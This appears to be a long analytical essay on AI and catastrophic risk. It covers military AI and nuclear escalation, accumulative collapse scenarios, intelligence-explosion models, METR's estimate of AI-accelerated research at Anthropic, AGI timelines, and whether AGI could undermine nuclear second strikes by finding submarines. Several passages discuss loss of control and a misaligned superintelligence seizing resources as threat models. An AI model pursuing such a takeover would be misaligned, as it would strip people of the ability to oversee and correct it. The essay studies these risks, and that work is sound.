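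*Grounded Scaling* (2026) accepts that institutions adopt technology slowly, but predicts a sharp acceleration once AI agents work in settings where they can reliably verify their results. It argues that gains compound past that threshold, but accepts that Narayanan and Kapoor have the better theory if agents' success rates rise smoothly instead. Medicine and energy could perhaps cross the threshold if simulations became good enough to replace most experiments, although engineers would still have to build the power plants.

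The risks from climate change and nuclear weapons have not started to change as quickly as AI has. Fossil fuel emissions are barely falling in 2026, and New START expired without a replacement. This is only weak evidence about AGI, which doesn't yet exist, but it's a good reason not to treat an AI breakthrough in mathematics as a sign that emissions or arsenals are about to shrink.

### Whether the hoped-for benefits justify present risks

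If the benefits of AGI would take decades to arrive, there is less reason to accept serious risks now to get it sooner. Some enthusiasts would speed up AI development despite its heavy energy use because they expect superintelligence to solve climate change. *What Good is Superintelligent AI?*, a philosophical chapter for a forthcoming book on AI ethics, finds too little reason to believe them. A machine with every kind of intelligence to the highest possible degree might solve any soluble problem, but nobody knows how to build one, and its calculations could take too long to help with climate change. A more limited machine might be useful sooner, but only if it had the particular abilities the problem requires. The chapter argues that enthusiasts rarely explain how superhuman creativity or social skill would solve problems like global warming.

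Much of the chapter's evidence about AI's weaknesses is from before 2025 and is now outdated. It is still reasonable to demand an explanation, because the world has been slow to build many of the low-carbon technologies it already has. But the gamble can be worth taking even if the benefits are doubtful. Suppose faster AI development added 10 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide and would prevent 200 billion if it worked. It would lower expected emissions if its chance of working was above 5%, which even a fairly sceptical person might accept.

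The risk of losing control of AI is a stronger objection. Developing AGI faster leaves less time to make it safe, and even one extra percentage point of extinction risk would be a lot to accept in exchange for solving climate change sooner, since few specialists expect climate change to cause extinction.

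## The view that AI matters mainly by worsening existing dangers

AI could make a catastrophe more likely without transforming the economy or becoming superintelligent. A false report from a faulty military AI system might push two nuclear powers into war, and widespread AI-generated falsehoods might keep people from cooperating in a pandemic. People who hold this third view worry mainly about AI worsening existing dangers. They may also expect AGI, but they think weaker systems can do enough damage on their own.

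### AI as a risk factor

Ord calls something a risk factor if it raises the chance of an existential catastrophe from other causes, or makes people less able to respond to one. A common example is a war between great powers, which might not itself end civilisation but could lead countries to use nuclear weapons or build something worse. Ord took the idea from public health, where researchers count deaths from cancer and heart disease and also ask how much illness would disappear if nobody smoked.

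He has suggested that ending the threat of great-power war might remove as much as a tenth of this century's existential risk. He puts the total risk at about 17%, so a tenth would be about 1.7 percentage points, more than eight times his direct estimates for nuclear war and climate change combined. The contributions of different risk factors can overlap, since the same war might result from both great-power rivalry and AI.

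Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen (2022), in *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor*, apply the idea to AI less advanced than AGI. They argue that competition over AI could raise tensions between nuclear states and divert money and attention from other dangers. Social media algorithms that spread falsehoods could also weaken the response to several threats at once. People who distrust the authorities are less likely to accept quarantine or vaccines, and a divided public is less likely to support cuts in emissions. One disaster can also weaken the response to another, as some writers feared when Covid-19 drew attention away from climate change and nuclear proliferation.

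Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen deliberately said little about how AI could reduce these risks, for example by detecting cyberattacks. We therefore can't tell from their analysis whether AI raises the total risk.

AI could add substantially to the risk of global catastrophe by making nuclear war only moderately more likely. The 2022 tournament's superforecasters gave nuclear war a 4% chance of killing at least a tenth of humanity. If AI made nuclear war one and a half times as likely, that chance would rise to 6%, and the increase would equal their whole estimate for catastrophe caused by AI. The same proportional increase would add little to their forecast for extinction, only about a tenth of the extinction risk they already attributed to AI.

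### Military AI

*Military Artificial Intelligence as a Contributor to Global Catastrophic Risk* (Maas, Lucero-Matteucci and Cooke, 2023) examines which military uses of AI could cause a global catastrophe, defined as at least a million deaths across several regions of the world over a period ranging from minutes to several years. This threshold is far lower than the tournament's, which was the death of a tenth of humanity.

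They thought autonomous weapons, which can attack targets without a human operator, were unlikely to reach even this threshold soon. Cost is not the main obstacle. They cite a calculation by the physicist Anthony Aguirre in which small killer drones cost $100 each, half of them fail, and delivery doubles the price. Causing 100,000 casualties would then take 200,000 drones and $40 million. At the same rate, a million casualties would take two million drones and $400 million, which many governments could afford.

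Maas and colleagues doubted that anyone could get enough drones, partly because a 2019 forecast predicted that the world would buy only about 2,000 attack drones in a decade. The war in Ukraine has made that forecast obsolete. Ukraine alone now makes millions of drones a year, though people still steer most of them. A better reason for doubt is that states wanting to kill on this scale already have more destructive weapons.

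Maas and colleagues were more worried about AI's effects on nuclear weapons. They describe six ways it could make nuclear war more likely:

- AI helps to decide whether to launch, or what to hit.
- Faster warfare gives leaders less time to think.
- AI fails in a system that nuclear forces depend on, such as the electricity grid.
- False information misleads leaders or the public during a crisis.
- AI helps attackers break into nuclear command and control.
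- AI helps one state to track another's submarines, or makes the other state fear that it can.

None of these requires AGI, and in several the danger comes from AI working badly. Maas and colleagues also describe catalytic escalation, in which a third party provokes a nuclear war between two states, perhaps with a cyberattack that each blames on the other. Their survey gives no probabilities, so it is better evidence that these routes exist than that AI has already raised the risk by much.

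### The 2026 Doomsday Clock

The experts who set the Doomsday Clock, the best-known public warning about global catastrophe, treat AI in much the same way. Every year they set the clock to show how close they think humanity is to destroying itself. In January 2026 they moved it from 89 to 85 seconds to midnight, the closest it has ever been. *It is now 85 seconds to midnight* (2026), published by the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, gives their reasons.

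The statement warns that the United States, Russia and China are adopting AI across their armed forces despite the dangers, and that AI could help someone design a pathogen that people have no effective defence against. It also warns that disinformation spread by AI could undermine the factual public debate needed to deal with nuclear war, pandemics and climate change. A longer companion piece, the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Disruptive technologies* (2026), adds that relying heavily on opaque AI could be dangerous even if a person always makes the final decision about nuclear weapons. The experts want the three powers to discuss guidelines for military AI, especially in nuclear command and control, and call for international cooperation to keep AI from being used to create biological threats.

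The clock expresses a judgement rather than a measurement, so a four-second move doesn't correspond to any particular increase in risk. AI was also only one of many reasons for the move. The statement calls the spread of autocracy a "threat accelerant", though its argument about disinformation gives AI a very similar role.

### Decisive and accumulative catastrophe

*Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) tries to explain how the dangers that AI makes worse could end civilisation. In what the paper calls a decisive catastrophe, an abrupt event kills everyone or permanently ruins humanity's prospects, as when a misaligned superintelligence seizes the world's resources. In an accumulative catastrophe, many smaller disruptions caused by AI weaken societies over time, until they collapse irreversibly after a shock that healthier societies might have survived.

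Her example is set in 2040, when AI assistants and networked devices run much of daily life. Personalised propaganda and convincing fakes have made rational public debate almost impossible. Criminals have turned household devices into networks for attacking power grids, and private laboratories with little expertise use AI to make deadlier pathogens. Constant surveillance leads people to censor themselves. Automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025, and the richest 0.1% control more than 70% of the world's wealth. The world economy has split into an American and a Chinese bloc.

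The collapse then goes as follows:

1. An AI-driven cyberattack knocks out power grids on three continents.
2. Essential services stop, and financial markets that were already unstable crash.
3. Protests and riots break out, and years of disinformation make it harder to restore order.
4. Small errors in AI systems grow under the strain, and healthcare and communications suffer further failures.
5. Governments are too busy with crises at home to organise a joint response, and regional conflicts grow into larger wars.
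6. So many essential systems have failed together that civilisation may never recover.

The first few steps are plausible, because modern payments, water supplies and hospitals all depend on electricity. The last step is much weaker. Kasirzadeh answers the objection that earlier collapses weren't permanent for humanity by arguing that the modern world is far more interconnected. Her example, Covid-19, quickly turned from a regional crisis into a global one, which shows that shocks spread fast but not that the world can't recover from them. Her final sequence also leaves out the engineered pathogens and doesn't mention nuclear weapons, although these are probably the most likely ways for such a crisis to kill billions.

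Kasirzadeh's example differs from a takeover mainly in that no single AI has to be powerful enough to overcome everyone else. Speed is a less important difference between the two kinds of catastrophe, since Kasirzadeh's example also ends suddenly. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025), a survey of AI dangers, likewise describes sudden collapses that come from interactions between AI systems after vulnerability has built up for some time.

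Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that the people in such scenarios hardly react. Kasirzadeh describes many ways for problems to reinforce one another but very little organised resistance. English textile workers smashed machines in 1811 and 1812, and American screenwriters demanded protection from AI in 2023. Unions and voters might similarly stop automation long before it eliminated 40% of jobs. Jedlička also expects countries to fare differently, which makes a simultaneous global collapse less likely. The European Union, for example, may be better able to absorb job losses.

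This is a good objection to the idea of a steady decline into disaster, but it slightly overstates what Kasirzadeh leaves out, since her diagram of the accumulative path allows for partial recoveries. Resistance could also add to the danger. Jedlička thinks the mere expectation of extremely powerful AI could provoke major social conflict, which would itself be a risk factor.

### An estimate of 12%

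Few people have tried to estimate how much of the existential risk from AGI would remain if nobody lost control of it. One entry to a 2023 essay contest run by Open Philanthropy, a grant-making foundation, put the chance of an AGI-related existential catastrophe at about 12%, assuming AGI arrives by 2070. Loss of control accounted for about half of that risk, and the rest came from causes such as AI-aided pandemics, nuclear war and permanent dictatorship.

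The entrants began with two forecasts from Metaculus, a public forecasting website. Forecasters there gave a 38% chance that the world's population would fall by at least a tenth within some five-year period before 2100, and a 46% chance that AI would be the cause if a global catastrophe happened. Multiplying the two gives about a 17% chance of an AI catastrophe. The entrants divided this by 65%, their figure for the chance of AGI by 2070, and got a 26% chance if AGI arrives by then.

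They then sketched 16 possible futures, which differed in how intense competition was, how fast takeoff was, whether one AI dominated, and whether AGI was aligned. After guessing the odds in each, they attributed 35% of catastrophes to loss of control and 65% to other causes. Their guesses imply that humanity would fail to recover from about 63% of the loss-of-control catastrophes and 35% of the others. Because the others were more common, the existential risks were almost equal, at 5.7% from loss of control and 6.0% from other causes.

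These figures are very weak, and the entrants admitted that most of their inputs were best guesses. Dividing by 65% is correct only if no AI catastrophe happens before 2100 in a world without AGI by 2070. That assumption excludes catastrophes caused by weaker AI, which people who hold this view worry about most. If the chance of AGI by 2070 were 90%, the same method would give a total of about 8.5%.

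The even split depends on equally uncertain guesses about recovery. For catastrophes without loss of control, the entrants put the chance of permanent damage between 20% and 55% in every future. Using 20% throughout would cut the 6.0% estimate to 3.4%, and using 55% would raise it to 9.3%. The estimate is a reasonable argument for looking beyond loss of control, but it can't show that the two risks are about the same size.

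### Whether societies could recover

People who expect superintelligence can agree that AI worsens older dangers and still think loss of control matters far more, because they believe only an AI takeover would rule out recovery.

Martin's *Overview and Analysis of Transformative AI Misuse* partly supports this objection. Martin thinks it highly plausible that AI will make civilisation more fragile, but rates the severity as moderate to low because fragility has no obvious path to existential catastrophe. The main exception is the spread of dangerous weapons technology. Martin considers war the biggest threat because it has clear routes to destruction on a huge scale. These ratings are based on intuition.

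A catastrophe that killed 90% of people would leave about 800 million, roughly the world's population in the 18th century, and one that killed 99.99% would leave about 800,000. Maas and colleagues cite analyses in which humanity would probably survive losses on this scale, but also the reply that the survivors might slowly die out or rebuild a society with much worse prospects. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) argue in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* that each step from an initial failure to extinction needs its own evidence, including a reason why recovery fails. Kasirzadeh's scenario doesn't meet that standard.

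Her defenders can reply that a society may not have recovered from one shock before the next comes. Suppose a society starts with 100 points of capacity to cope with disasters, loses 20 points in each shock, and rebuilds 2 points a year. If shocks come every ten years, the society recovers fully each time. If they come every five years, it regains only half of each loss, and the ninth shock, 40 years after the first and no worse, leaves it with nothing. AI could have this effect by making disasters more frequent, or by spreading distrust that slows rebuilding.

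Real societies, however, don't rebuild at a fixed rate. The first half of the twentieth century brought two world wars, an influenza pandemic and a global depression, yet by the late 1950s West Germany and Japan were richer than before the Second World War. They had help from the United States, whose industry had survived the war. Nobody could give such help if every major economy had collapsed, so a permanent collapse is more plausible if the shocks are worldwide and close together.

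Older dangers and loss of control are also more closely connected than the objection implies. Sienicki and Sienicki describe how people could gradually hand important decisions to AI until they had no realistic way to take them back, without a war or a sudden takeover. Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen add that an arms race could tempt developers to neglect safety, which would make a later AGI harder to control. Even someone who worries only about losing control of AGI therefore has a reason to care whether weaker AI is making countries more hostile to one another.

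## How soon AGI would come, and how fast it would advance

How long governments have to deal with these dangers depends on when AGI arrives and how long the takeoff to superintelligence lasts. Forecasts that give a single date often don't distinguish between the two. AGI could arrive in 2028 and take twenty years to lead to superintelligence, or arrive in 2050 and lead to it within six months.

For states that fear a rival, the length of takeoff matters more than the date AGI arrives. An early date leaves them less time to prepare, but once a rival has AGI, their safety depends on whether they can react before it gets far ahead. A missile submarine takes most of a decade to build, and arms control treaties usually take years to negotiate. If the quality of AI software doubles once a year, a country with a six-month lead has software 1.4 times as good as its rival's, but if it doubles every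 month, the leader's software is 64 times as good.

### How AI could speed up its own improvement

"Quality" here means how much cognitive work AI software can get out of a given set of chips. In the simplest model of an intelligence explosion, AI does all the research on AI software and the number of chips stays the same. Doubling the quality of the software then doubles the amount of research AI can do. But each improvement is also harder to find than the last. The model combines the two effects in one equation:

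software quality = (cumulative research effort)^r

The exponent r is the number of times quality doubles when total research doubles. For quality to double, total research has to grow by a factor of 2^(1/r), so each doubling takes 2^(1/r) times as much research as the one before. But AI does research twice as fast after each doubling, so the next one takes 2^(1/r)/2, or 2^(1/r − 1), times as long.

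Progress accelerates if r is above 1 and slows down if r is below 1. The table assumes that the first doubling takes six months.

| r | Length of each doubling, compared with the one before | Time for ten doublings (about a thousandfold gain) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 1.35 times | 27 years |
| 1 | the same | 5 years |
| 1.2 | 0.89 times | 3 years 2 months |
| 1.5 | 0.79 times | 2 years 2 months |

Small differences in r therefore matter enormously.

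### Estimates of r

Nobody can measure r directly, because AI has never done all the research on AI. Researchers estimate it from the history of other software. Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho, then at the research organisation Epoch AI, studied several kinds of software in *Estimating Idea Production* (2024). They estimated r at around 0.8 for the chess program Stockfish but above 1 for computer vision.

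Davidson and Houlden, in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025), used a range for r from 0.4 to 3.6, with a median of 1.2. If r is equally likely to fall anywhere in that range on a logarithmic scale, there is about a 58% chance that it is above 1. They guessed that once AI could do all AI research, there was about a 60% chance that it would make more than three years of ordinary AI progress in less than one year, and about a 20% chance that it would make more than ten years of progress in that time.

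These estimates are shaky. It's hard to say how much research went into a piece of software. Researchers' computing power also usually grew along with their numbers, so past progress doesn't show what adding researchers alone would have achieved. The value of r could also fall as software approaches the best that a given chip can run.

### Computing power and experiments

The simple model leaves out experiments. AI researchers test most of their ideas by training models, which takes computing power however clever the researchers are. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a formula from Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher:

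pace of software progress ∝ (research labour)^0.55 × (research computing power)^0.45

With computing power fixed, ten times as much labour speeds up progress about 3.5-fold, and a hundred times as much speeds it up about 13-fold.

With this formula in the feedback model, doubling the quality of the software speeds up research by a factor of only 1.46, so r has to exceed 1.8 for progress to accelerate. At r = 1.5, each doubling takes 8% longer than the one before, whereas in the simple model it took 21% less time.

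That adjustment is probably too pessimistic, because better software also reduces the computation that experiments need. If training a model to a given standard takes half as much computation, a company can run twice as many experiments. The saving is smaller if researchers can only learn what they need from experiments close to the size of the newest models.

But the formula may also be too optimistic, because in it, extra labour can always make up for a shortage of computing power. If half the time in a research project is spent waiting for training runs that nobody can shorten, even unlimited labour can only double the pace.

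Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, writes in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that better algorithms have driven most of the recent growth in what models can do. Most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026 used fewer than 10^26 operations in training, and outsiders have typically overestimated the amount. Progress therefore doesn't seem to need ever-larger training runs. But Kaplan thinks computing power may still be the most important resource for AI research, and a company can keep its final training runs the same size while spending far more on experiments.

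### How short a research cycle can get

Taken literally, the simple model with r = 1.5 gives infinitely many doublings in 29 months. Ord (2026) explains in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* that this is even less realistic than it looks, because the equation treats improvement as continuous. In practice, people or AI systems have to design, train and test a new model before it can help build the next one. Ord calls the length of this cycle the generation time.

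He proves that capability can reach infinity by a fixed date only if the time between generations shrinks towards zero fast enough. In an example from the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff, AI researchers double computing speeds in two years, then in one year, then in six months, and would finish infinitely many doublings within four years. If every cycle takes at least a month, capability cannot reach infinity by any fixed date, however much each generation improves on the last.

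Ord thinks it very likely that cycles of AI improvement have some minimum length. They range from seconds, for changing the software tools around a model, to decades, for replacing the most advanced chipmaking machines. The quick cycles affect only a small part of what makes AI better at research. He finds it plausible that progress would speed up, settle at a fast but steady exponential rate and eventually level off.

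The length of the shortest possible cycle matters most to a rival state. If r is 1.5 and each generation doubles the quality of the software, the ninth doubling in the simple model takes less than a month. With a minimum cycle of one month, progress would settle at about that point into one doubling a month, or 4,096-fold a year. For a government trying to keep up, the difference between that and infinitely fast progress would hardly matter. If the minimum were six months, though, progress would never exceed fourfold a year, unless later generations brought larger gains. Ord suggests that governments could require leading AI companies to report their generation times.

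He also points out that the usual model describes an explosion in efficiency, which might not bring equal gains in intelligence. AI trained mainly on checkable tasks might not become good at work that nobody knows how to grade, even with unlimited computing power.

### Software, chips and factories

In *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (2025), Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill consider AI that improves AI software, designs better chips and builds more chip factories. Software is the fastest to change because it can run on existing hardware. New chip designs take longer to reach data centres, and new factories take years to build. The paper argues that each kind of improvement could speed up AI progress by itself, so a stall in software might only delay an intelligence explosion.

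It estimates that all three together could increase effective computing power by 20 to 30 orders of magnitude before reaching physical limits. We can infer little about the speed of progress from how far away those limits are, because even 20 orders of magnitude, or about 66 doublings, would take five and a half years at one doubling a month but 66 years at one a year.

The three types would look very different to a rival. A single company could go through a software explosion in its existing data centres, and outsiders might see almost nothing. An explosion that needed new factories would involve suppliers in many countries, and satellites could watch the construction, so rivals would have more warning and more ways to interfere.

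### Thorstad's objections

David Thorstad argues in *Against the Singularity Hypothesis* (2025) that there is too little evidence for an intelligence explosion, in which self-improving AI would quickly become orders of magnitude more intelligent than the average person. He considers this an extraordinary claim, and thinks its defenders rely on assumptions about growth that they haven't justified.

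One of his reasons is that ideas get harder to find. Doubling the density of transistors on a chip now takes about 18 times as many researchers as it did in the early 1970s. But r already accounts for this. Over the roughly four decades that figure covers, density doubled about 21 times while research effort doubled about four times, which makes r about 5 for chips, far above the threshold of 1. However, denser chips add to research only after someone has manufactured and bought them, so the history of chips is better evidence that a hardware explosion could keep going than that it would be quick.

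Thorstad's argument about bottlenecks is stronger. The obvious bottlenecks are experiments and chip production, and Tadepalli's formula shows that even a moderate shortage of computing power can turn acceleration into a slowdown.

He also argues that huge increases in computing power have often produced only steady improvements, for instance in chess and weather forecasting. The chess example is weaker than it looks because, as Ord points out, chess ratings are logarithmic. If a program gains a steady 100 points a year, its odds of beating a fixed opponent multiply by about 1.8 every year. Weather is a better example, because each extra day of accurate forecasts takes far more computing power than the last, and measuring progress on a different scale wouldn't change that. AI might therefore improve explosively at some tasks and hardly at all at others.

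Physical limits, another of Thorstad's reasons, seem less pressing. The human brain runs on about 20 watts, and one Nvidia H100, a common AI chip, can draw more than 30 times as much, so computing could probably become much more efficient.

Thorstad makes a good case that nobody has shown an intelligence explosion to be likely, but this doesn't show that one is unlikely. Rivals could also have reason to worry about a much smaller advance than the one he has in mind. A country that made three years of AI progress in one might alarm its neighbours even if its AI were not orders of magnitude more intelligent than any human.

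### Whether AI is already speeding up AI research

The best evidence comes from METR, an organisation that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities. Its staff spent 11 weeks at Anthropic between August and October 2026, interviewed about 15 employees, and examined internal data on benchmarks, computing power and staffing. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concludes that the company is probably improving its models about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025, at least on well-specified tasks.

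METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8 (Bot Mutiny, *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast*, 2026). METR guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the current acceleration. It found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year (Lorica, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, 2026).

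The estimate warrants caution. It ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how METR analysed the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 when it includes other companies' models. Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders can't check the reasoning.

Tadepalli disputes the 80%. METR was confident that faster growth in training computation didn't explain the acceleration, but that doesn't rule out growth in the computing power researchers use for experiments. If AI made Anthropic's researchers more productive, the company had a strong incentive to give them more computing power. Under his formula, doubling both labour and computing power doubles the pace of progress, while doubling labour alone raises it by only 46%. Tadepalli concludes that AI's share is below half. The correction seems fair, though AI deserves some indirect credit if the company bought the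 extra computing power because AI could use it.

Speeding up one part of a project can also create a backlog in another. AI Forecast Ledger's *The Wire* (2026) describes a study, reported by Ars Technica in October, in which programmers using AI agents produced more code but not more finished software, because people still had to review the code.

Staff surveys are much weaker evidence. In a review of an earlier Anthropic risk report, METR (2026) objected to a staff survey's sample size and framing, and noted that such questions are hard to answer accurately. In a 2025 METR trial, experienced programmers took 19% longer when they could use AI tools, yet afterwards thought the tools had made them about 20% faster. AI has improved greatly since then, but people may still misjudge how much it helps them.

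### Whether AI has good research judgement

To take over AI research, AI needs to choose good experiments as well as write code. In TasteVal, Jaffe and Sherburn tried to measure skill at choosing experiments separately from coding ability. The AI under test could only propose experiments and interpret the results, while a second model, the same in every trial, did the programming. Each attempt had 40 hours of computing time on a single H100 GPU. Human experts worked under the same rules.

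Claude Opus 5.5 is 2.3 times as efficient as the best human attempts, though the confidence interval is wide (1.15 to 4.37). The trend is more striking, with the efficiency of leading models doubling about every 14 months until December 2025 and about every three months since. METR's data also show an acceleration starting in late 2025, so either result is less likely to be an accident of one benchmark.

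But the quality of the models' final results has doubled about every 14.6 months throughout, with no acceleration. AI is reaching a given result with much less computation, which is enough to speed up routine research. It is less clear whether this is enough for an intelligence explosion, especially if that requires discoveries that people would not have made.

Jaffe and Sherburn also looked for new ideas in 540 of the models' final submissions. Most tuned or combined published methods, some modified them, and none contained a component new to the literature. The human experts didn't invent anything either, so this result is weaker evidence about AI than it might seem.

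The tasks were also unusually well defined, with a clear score and quick feedback. When the researchers withheld the scoring method on four tasks, Opus 5.0's efficiency fell from 1.12 times the human level to 0.54, though with so few tasks the drop could be due to chance. This comparison puts the model at a disadvantage, because the humans had known how their work would be scored. AI was much cheaper, with an average attempt costing $282 with Opus 5.5 and $9,123 with a human expert.

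AI does worse at deciding what to study, which TasteVal doesn't test. Zhong, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *IdeaTaste*, gave six models the research literature up to 2025 and compared more than 90,000 of their proposals with what scientists published in 2026. The models matched the broad directions of research but were much worse at matching concrete approaches. A proposal can be good even if nobody published it, so this comparison partly measures conformity. In a test by Anthropic, experienced researchers chose between AI safety proposals, and the best model made the same choice 60% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The company estimates that other human researchers would agree 77% of the time.

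### Forecasts of when AGI will arrive

Rendall and colleagues report that the combined forecast from the 2023 survey of 2,778 AI researchers gave even odds that AI could outperform people at nearly all tasks by 2047. When the surveyors asked about the automation of every occupation instead, the date was 2116. The two questions are similar enough that the 69-year gap suggests the respondents had no settled view. More than half also thought there was at least an even chance that technology would advance over ten times faster within five years of AI outperforming people. The survey is now mainly of historical interest because it predates AI agents that can do a day's programming.

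The most closely argued of the recent forecasts that AGI will come soon is *Q3.5 Timelines Update* by Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), from the AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*. They all expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027 unless there is a substantial deliberate slowdown. By this they mean, roughly, an AI so good that a company would rather rely on it alone than on the world's best human researchers without AI. They also give a 35–65% chance that AI able to beat top experts at virtually everything will arrive before 2028. That is a higher bar than AGI as defined here, so their odds of AGI by then should be at least as high.

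They used several methods to date the superhuman AI researcher:

| Method | Date |
|---|---|
| Their own model, adjusted to match METR's estimate | February 2027 |
| Extending the recent trend in AI's research judgement | July or September 2027 |
| Extending the growth in AI's help with research per unit of benchmark progress | July or December 2027 |
| Extending the share of its research that Anthropic has automated | late 2027 |
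| Extending staff reports of how much AI helps them | mid-2028 |

The agreement is weaker evidence than it looks because the methods overlap and rely heavily on about a year of data from one company. The METR report was also the biggest reason for the new forecast. Lifland and colleagues calculate from METR's figures that AI is progressing about 1.7 times as fast as it otherwise would. In August, the chance of such a speedup by November was less than 4% in even the most aggressive version of their model.

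Such a surprise is a good reason to change a forecast, but the new forecast depends on the 1.7 figure being right. Suppose Anthropic's progress is only 1.4 times its old pace, as in METR's comparison with other companies, and AI caused half of the increase, roughly as Tadepalli argues. AI would then be speeding up progress by a factor of about 1.2. Lifland and colleagues use that figure for May 2026 in one version of their model, so AI would be half a year behind where they think it is and also improving its own research more slowly. Their forecast dates would probably be considerably more than six months later.

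Forecasters have also expected sudden acceleration before. Greenblatt (2025) recalled in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* finding the arguments for very fast progress in 2025 reasonably compelling. By August, the length of software task that AI could complete was doubling every 135 days, compared with about 210 historically. Progress was perhaps 50% faster, but the very large jumps that some had thought possible had not happened.

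The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* reported that Kokotajlo had moved his median date for AI that a company would keep over all its human programmers from late 2029 to mid-2028. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) then reported little change in August, three months before the sharp revision. Forecasts that move this much with each new piece of evidence shouldn't inspire much confidence in a particular year.

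Still, the sceptical readings mainly dispute how much AI is helping, and most imply that it helps at least somewhat. AGI within a few years is now a serious possibility, but the evidence about how long takeoff would last is much weaker. If the pace doubles at one company, that doesn't show whether r is above 1, and Ord warns that no finite run of data can settle whether growth will eventually become explosive.

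If experiments are a bottleneck, governments could also lengthen takeoff by limiting the computing power available for AI research. Tadepalli thinks his analysis favours such limits for this reason. Under his formula, halving research computing power would slow software progress by about 27%. A limit that stayed fixed while AI labour grew would matter more, because it could keep each improvement from speeding up the next enough to sustain an explosion.

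## Whether AGI could defeat a nuclear second strike

A lead in AI could give a country better weapons and a far larger economy, but the country still could not safely invade a rival able to destroy its cities in return. *Nuclear Deterrence in the Age of AGI* (Goldstein and Salib, 2025) therefore argues that whether rivals can still retaliate matters more than who builds AGI first. The winner of the race could demand tribute or territory from anyone if AGI took away that ability, but otherwise it would not rule the world.

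James Fearon, in his chapter for Kreps and colleagues, compares conventional war to a wrestling match and a nuclear crisis to an auction. The stronger wrestler can win even if he cares less about the result. In the auction, each side bids by accepting a higher risk of nuclear war, so the weaker country can win if it cares more about what is at stake. Sam Winter-Levy and Nikita Lalwani, who wrote about AI and deterrence for *Foreign Affairs* in 2025, made a similar point in an interview that 80,000 Hours published in March 2026. The American economy is about 15 times the size of Russia's, but by threatening to escalate, Russia can still limit what the United States demands of it.

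Nuclear deterrence only protects a country's most important interests. American nuclear weapons didn't stop Russia from invading Ukraine, because nobody believed the United States would risk its own cities over it. Goldstein and Salib expect that if the United States lost the AI race, it could still defend its own territory but could not credibly threaten nuclear war over Chinese expansion in the South China Sea. An AI lead would therefore be very valuable even if every nuclear arsenal remained intact.

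To escape retaliation altogether, an attacker would have to destroy its rival's weapons, stop the order to use them, or shoot down whatever the rival launched. The positions of missile silos are known, and their missiles could survive an attack mainly because a country can fire them on warning. Most of the dispute is about submarines, mobile launchers, missile defence, and nuclear command and control (the sensors, communications and procedures by which leaders detect an attack and order a launch).

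### How close to perfect a first strike must be

Suppose a country has ten missile submarines at sea, and an attacker has a 95% chance of locating each one. If those chances are independent, the attacker has only a 60% chance of locating all ten (0.95 to the tenth power). With a 99% chance for each, the chance of locating all ten is 90%. Winter-Levy says that one submarine can carry as many as 200 warheads, so a single submarine that the attacker missed could destroy most of the attacker's large cities.

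The number of submarines at sea matters too:

| Chance of locating each submarine | All located, 1 at sea | All located, 3 at sea | All located, 10 at sea |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 95% | 86% | 60% |
| 99% | 99% | 97% | 90% |
| 99.9% | 99.9% | 99.7% | 99% |

Most countries keep only a fraction of their missile submarines on patrol in peacetime. Britain, which has no other nuclear weapons, often has just one at sea, so it is much more exposed than the ten-submarine example suggests.

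The chances of finding each submarine are also unlikely to be independent, because a navy's submarines may share the same quiet propeller or type of decoy. If whatever hid one submarine hid them all, the attacker would find all ten 95% of the time and none the other 5%. Correlation can therefore make complete success more likely than the simple calculation implies, but it also makes failure far worse.

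A leader would have no good way to check a tracking estimate of 95% or 99%. Suppose analysts think they can locate each of ten submarines with 99% probability, but there is a one-in-ten chance that the defender has a secret countermeasure that cuts this to 50%. The chance of finding all ten drops from 90% to 81%. Even if tracking were flawless without the countermeasure, the one-in-ten chance that it exists would limit the chance of finding all ten to 90%.

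An attacker could remove some of the doubt in peacetime. Submarines eventually return to port, so a navy that thinks it has followed one for two months can check whether it arrives when expected. But the defender may be saving its best decoys for a crisis, and no country can rehearse destroying all of another's submarines, launchers and silos within the same few minutes. Fearon doubts that AGI could reliably estimate the chance that an operation with thousands of uncertain steps would succeed. Lalwani asks whether an American president who was told that an AI had found all of China's nuclear weapons would believe it, and then be certain enough to attack.

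Some strategists think an attacker could gain from a first strike that fell well short of destroying every enemy weapon. They reason that losing two cities is very different from losing twenty, an idea called damage limitation that has long been part of American policy. Most academic specialists reply that if even a tenth of Russia's or China's weapons got through, the result would be so terrible that "winning" would mean little. Which view is right probably depends on the circumstances. Starting a war in peacetime and losing two cities would be absurd, but a leader who believed that nuclear war was about to begin anyway might strike first to lose fewer cities, so an AI that could find most of a rival's weapons would be most dangerous in a crisis.

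### Finding submarines

The ocean covers about 360 million square kilometres. Seawater blocks radar and nearly all other electromagnetic signals, so navies mostly have to listen for submarines. Submarines are now so quiet that they sometimes collide underwater, and growing ship traffic adds to the background noise.

AI could help find submarines by combining clues that are too faint to be useful separately, such as underwater sounds, small magnetic disturbances and traces of a wake in satellite radar images. In *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* (2026), Govind Pimpale, a research fellow at the Foundation for American Innovation think tank, makes one of the most detailed arguments that this could work. In his scenario, large constellations of radar and laser satellites would catch glimpses of submarines, and underwater drones would then follow them. He acknowledges that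 moving submarines leave a detectable wake only in certain conditions, and that the lasers could find stationary ones only in clear weather.

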